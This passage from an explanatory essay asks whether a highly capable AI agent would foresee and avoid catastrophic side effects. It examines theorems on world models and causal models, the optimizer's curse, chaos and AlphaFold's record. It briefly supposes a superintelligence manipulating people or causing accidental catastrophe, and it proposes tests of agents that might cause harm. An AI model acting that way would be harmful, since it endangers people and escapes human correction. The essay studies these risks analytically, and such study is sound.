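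This result is much stronger evidence than the retrospective one because later corrections could not have influenced the forecasts. But it covers only one season, and relative performance can vary considerably from year to year. The system also worked with little past data on RSV hospitalizations, but RSV is a familiar disease that returns most winters. No AI-written model has yet been tested on forecasting a new pandemic in real time.

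## What the record implies about superhuman foresight

Publishing a forecast can change the course of an epidemic, and a powerful AI system's actions could change far more. One argument that very capable AI is unlikely to cause a disaster by accident depends on the system foreseeing those effects.

### The argument from competence

The argument has four steps:

1. Causing a global catastrophe takes great competence.
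2. Such competence includes predicting what one's actions will do.
3. An agent that foresees a catastrophe and does not want one will do something else.
4. An agent capable of causing a catastrophe will therefore not cause one by accident.

The argument does not apply to an agent that wants a catastrophe or is indifferent to one. It also assumes that the skill needed to do something comes with knowledge of its side effects, which has not always been true of people. Making chlorofluorocarbons took knowledge of chemistry but not of the stratosphere, and companies sold them as refrigerants for more than 40 years before Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

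Learned predictors can be highly accurate on average and still fail seriously in particular cases. The FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather well but could not predict a Category 5 storm, and co-folding models still placed ATP in a binding pocket that researchers had destroyed. A defender of the argument could reply that a superhuman system would know far more about side effects than the chemists of 1930 did, but these failures give some reason to doubt that.

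These systems only predict. An agent that pursues long-term goals may need a more complete picture of the world, and some theoretical work addresses how complete it has to be.

### What a capable agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a world with a finite number of states, in which action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P. An agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The researchers prove that its choices then reveal an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

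$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate comes from repeatedly offering the agent a choice between two goals that it cannot pursue together. A competent agent tends to pick the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choices provide evidence about the probabilities.

This supports the claim that competence includes prediction, but the guarantee is weak for rare events. If δ is 0.2 and n is 101, the error in the probability of a result that occurs half the time is at most 0.08. For a result with a probability of 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.005, so the theorem allows the agent to treat the event as impossible. The agent would have to handle goals of about 2,500 steps before the permitted error fell to 0.001. An imperfect agent need not learn every unlikely transition, as Richens and colleagues note, so it could miss a rare but disastrous side effect.

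In an experiment using a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions, some agents did well on average at long goals, but every agent failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the world from the agents' choices, so an agent can have good knowledge overall and still fail badly in particular cases.

The proof assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, that the world's rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption is standard in this field, but it excludes irreversible events such as extinctions. Richens and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, though it limits how far their theorem applies to catastrophes.

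### Predicting the effects of an action

Predicting what will happen is also different from predicting what an action will change. Suppose a quarter of the lakes in a region are cold and the rest are warm. Nine in ten cold lakes have clear water, compared with one in ten warm lakes. Trout also live in nine in ten cold lakes and one in ten warm ones, but they have no effect on the water. A model could use the presence of trout to predict which lakes are clear, but adding trout to a lake would not make it clearer.

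In a survey of these lakes, 70% of those with trout would be clear, compared with 13% of the others. A predictor trained on the survey would do just as well on lakes left out of it, so an ordinary test would reveal no problem. But if an agent stocked every lake with trout to make the water clear, only 30% of the lakes would be clear, the same as before:

$$P(\text{clear}\mid\text{trout})=0.70,\qquad P(\text{clear}\mid do(\text{trout}))=0.30$$

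The word "do" marks an intervention, in which someone sets a variable's value instead of observing it. Google may have intervened in its own flu model this way when it began suggesting flu-related searches.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of interventions must have learned such causal relations. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains the intuition that, to keep controlling an outcome as conditions change, an agent must account for the causes of that outcome, the causes of those causes, and so on.

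The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. In the lake example, an agent bets on whether a lake will be clear. An experimenter announces that she will clean the lake with probability q and otherwise stock it with trout. If cleaning always works, the chance of clear water is q + 0.3(1 − q), which passes one half when q is about 0.29. An agent that understands the lakes will switch its bet at that value of q, and the experimenter can use it to recover the 0.3 chance that a stocked lake is clear. An agent that relies on the survey's 70% will bet on clear water every time. With enough mixtures of interventions, the experimenter can recover every causal relation that affects the agent's score.

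The theorem requires the agent to perform well under all such mixtures, even those that change variables it cannot observe, although it may be told which intervention has occurred. If it performs slightly below the best possible level, the recovered model is approximate and may omit weak causal links.

The original proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the world, which would exclude the actions that matter most here. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment.

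The extended theorem shows that robust agents have causal knowledge, but not that powerful agents have foresight. The competence argument also requires powerful agents to be robust, in particular to the changes their own actions cause. Richens and Everitt point out that training cannot produce a causal model if the training data contain too little information to identify one. For example, a survey that recorded trout and clear water but not temperature could not rule out the idea that trout clear the water.

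Success at ordinary goals is limited evidence of causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal at every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It needs that knowledge only when the environment changes.

An agent can partly account for what it doesn't know. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that assigns probabilities to different ways the world may have changed. If a plan has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 200, its expected value is −11 and the planner should reject it. But this protects only against changes that the planner includes.

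### Choosing the best-looking plan

An agent that compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted result is also selecting for errors in its predictions. Suppose 100 plans all have a true value of zero, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error ε with a standard deviation of 1. The predictions are right on average, but the expected value of the highest one is

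$$E[\max(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_{100})]\approx 2.5$$

The agent picks a plan that looks worth about 2.5 and gains nothing. With 10,000 plans, the chosen plan looks worth about 3.9. Decision analysts call this overestimation the optimizer's curse.

Searching is still worthwhile when the plans differ in value. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the plan that looks best out of 100 has a predicted value of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8, on average. An agent that knows the size of its errors can correct for this overestimate by halving every prediction.

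The correction is harder if some predictions are less reliable than others and the agent cannot tell which. Suppose again that all the plans are worth zero, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for 50 familiar plans and 2 for 50 unfamiliar ones. The highest predicted value will be about 1.1 among the familiar plans and about 4.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so an agent that trusts all its predictions equally will nearly always choose an unfamiliar plan. Errors can differ this much in practice. In Martius and Lampert's pendulum experiment, the network's error was about 26 times as large in the widest test as within the training range.

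Protein designers have a similar problem when they select designs that score well with AlphaFold 3 but do not bind. A laboratory test at least catches the mistake before anyone relies on the protein.

A missed catastrophe is somewhat different, because overlooking a disaster makes a plan look no better than a harmless one. The search will favour dangerous plans only if whatever makes them dangerous, such as their scale, also makes them look valuable. That seems plausible for plans to alter the climate or release a self-spreading organism, but it is an inference from the arithmetic, and researchers have not measured it in the predictors discussed so far.

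### Chaos and computing cost

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos makes some events impossible to predict for any intelligence, however great.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round bumpers. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of

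$$5^{12}\approx 244\text{ million}$$

An error the size of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, has then grown to about 2.4 centimetres, roughly the size of a bumper. AI Impacts, the research group that published the post, concludes that nobody can predict the ball's path beyond 12 bounces, because nobody can measure its position more precisely than the size of an atom. The butterfly effect makes the limit stricter for weather.

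Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system can often be predicted even when its exact path cannot. Some catastrophes depend mainly on such statistics. For example, an agent could foresee that a plan would warm the planet without knowing the weather on any particular day. In other chaotic systems, the statistics change unpredictably or depend on how the system starts.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that arguments of this kind apply equally to people, who nonetheless achieve many goals in a chaotic world. A reply to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* adds that control usually means avoiding situations that require impossible predictions. Good pinball players, for example, try to keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the table.

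On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* disagreed about how far such control could go. One argued that chaotic systems are easy to steer, because an agent that knows the system well enough can redirect it with tiny nudges. Another replied that this requires constant intervention, and that the system will stop behaving as intended once the agent loses contact with it.

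The disagreement matters for accidents because avoiding chaos can help an agent achieve its goals without helping it foresee the side effects of something it cannot undo. A pinball player can catch the ball on a flipper and start again, but an organism that reproduces may spread too far to contain before anyone notices a problem. Heninger and Johnson suggest that unpredictable human behaviour might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. They do not apply the point to accidents, but the same unpredictability would also make it harder for the superintelligence to foresee how people would respond to its actions.

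Other predictions are possible in principle but would take too much computation. An exact quantum description of 28 electrons, with only ten possible positions along each of three directions, needs

$$10^{3\times28}=10^{84}$$

numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations such as density functional theory instead. Better methods may reduce the errors in these approximations, but no amount of computing can supply missing facts, such as which impurities a crystal contains or how an undiscovered species will respond to a new competitor.

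### AlphaFold as evidence

Confident claims that something is too hard to predict can be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, argued in 2008 that a superintelligence could work out how at least some specially chosen proteins fold, and some people doubted even that. AlphaFold 2, which was far from a superintelligence, later predicted the structures of ordinary proteins accurately. Yudkowsky treats this as evidence that sceptics underestimate what intelligence can predict.

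According to *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, Yudkowsky reasons that natural proteins fold reliably and evolution has repeatedly found new ones that do, so the problem must have a structure that machines can learn. The essay objects that evolution kept only a tiny, orderly set of proteins. In its general form, protein folding is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every case quickly. On this view, AlphaFold learned to handle the proteins that evolution kept, which is little evidence of how well machines could handle arbitrary chains of amino acids.

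A program specialised to evolved proteins can work outside that set, although the essay claims it must fail there. A problem that is hard in its worst cases can be easy in many others. Scientists have used AlphaFold 3 to help design new proteins that work, and OpenFold predicted kinds of structure that were almost absent from its training data. A weaker version of the objection still fits the record well, because AlphaFold relies heavily on the sequences of related proteins, and co-folding models become less accurate as ligand positions differ more from those in their training data.

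Yudkowsky's original claim was about proteins chosen to be easy to predict. An agent that designs its own proteins can choose them this way, but it cannot choose how an ecosystem or a society will respond once a protein leaves the laboratory. AlphaFold's success is therefore better evidence that an AI could design something powerful than that it would foresee the consequences of using it.

### Simulating, testing and holding back

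Several of the failures in the record shrank with better models or fairer scoring. Newer learned ensembles did well on record heat when researchers also counted false alarms. The largest new models of atomic forces showed little softening, and a simple correction removed most of AIFS's average wind error in tropical cyclones.

A future system may also be familiar with more kinds of consequences than people are. GraphCast may have predicted Dubai's flood through translocation, by learning from similar storms elsewhere. An AI trained on far more of science and history might recognise that an apparently unprecedented action resembles something that happened in another place or field.

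People could make some improvements, such as the AIFS correction, only because they could measure the original failures. A first catastrophe would provide that information too late, although smaller accidents might provide some of it in time.

GraphCast forecasts from whatever weather data it receives, but a general agent could also seek out new information. If it were unsure how trout affect lakes, it could stock some lakes at random and compare them with the rest. If an experiment were too dangerous, it could run a physics-based simulation instead. An AI system has already written epidemic models that matched or beat ensembles from expert teams.

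Small experiments can miss effects that appear only at a larger scale, such as the extra runoff after heavy rain saturates a catchment. Simulations can cover larger events, but their equations and starting data limit their accuracy.

The agent can also choose not to act. This makes the competence argument more plausible, because the agent then only has to recognise that it cannot rule out a catastrophe, rather than foresee one. But the record on recognising when a prediction is unreliable is mixed. AlphaFold's confidence scores are informative for ordinary proteins but can be badly misleading for proteins that switch between two folds.

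Experience alone also cannot easily establish that an action is safe enough. If a disaster would be a million times as bad as a plan is good, the plan is worth carrying out only if the chance of disaster is below about one in a million. After n independent trials without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on its probability p is approximately

$$p<\frac{3}{n}$$

Reaching the required confidence would therefore take about three million harmless trials. An agent that cannot run that many would have to rely on theory, take reversible steps, or refuse every untested action. Refusing would make it less useful, and its developers might prefer a bolder system.

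### From narrow predictors to general agents

How much the record says about general agents depends on what caused each failure:

| Cause of the failure | Example | Would a general agent have the same problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The network's design | The maximum river flow that an LSTM can predict | Not if it can use another kind of model |
| The training method | Weak hurricanes in AIFS forecasts | Not if it detects and corrects the error |
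| Data that fit several explanations | The separate effects of warmer seas and carbon dioxide | Yes, unless theory or experiments can separate them |
| People who respond to predictions | Changes in behaviour during an epidemic | Yes, perhaps more so, because people would also respond to its actions |
| Chaos | The path of a pinball | Yes, unless it can avoid depending on the details |

The last column is an inference, because the studies tested predictors and not general agents. An LSTM's performance ceiling or a blurred hurricane forecast is probably weak evidence of what a superhuman system could foresee. The climate results are more relevant, because no system, however intelligent, can extract a distinction that the available information does not contain.

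Richens and Everitt also distinguish accurate predictors from robust agents. They cite AlphaFold as a system that predicts well but has not improved scientists' understanding of the underlying biochemistry, and argue that robust control requires a causal model. If they are right, a general agent able to cope with many changes in its environment would need a causal model, unlike AlphaFold.

Richens and colleagues add that no agent can be guaranteed to achieve long-term goals in a domain whose workings it cannot learn. This supports the competence argument when a catastrophe requires detailed control of the domain where it occurs. This limit offers less protection when an agent acts in a domain it understands and causes harm in one it does not, as people did with refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer.

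Researchers could test this more directly by adapting the cyclone experiment. They could train agents in a simulated world with every example of one harmful side effect removed, then give them a goal that is easier to reach by causing it. The agents might predict the harm, run a small test first, refuse to act, or go ahead. Repeating the test with and without letting the agents experiment would show how much experimenting makes up for the missing examples.
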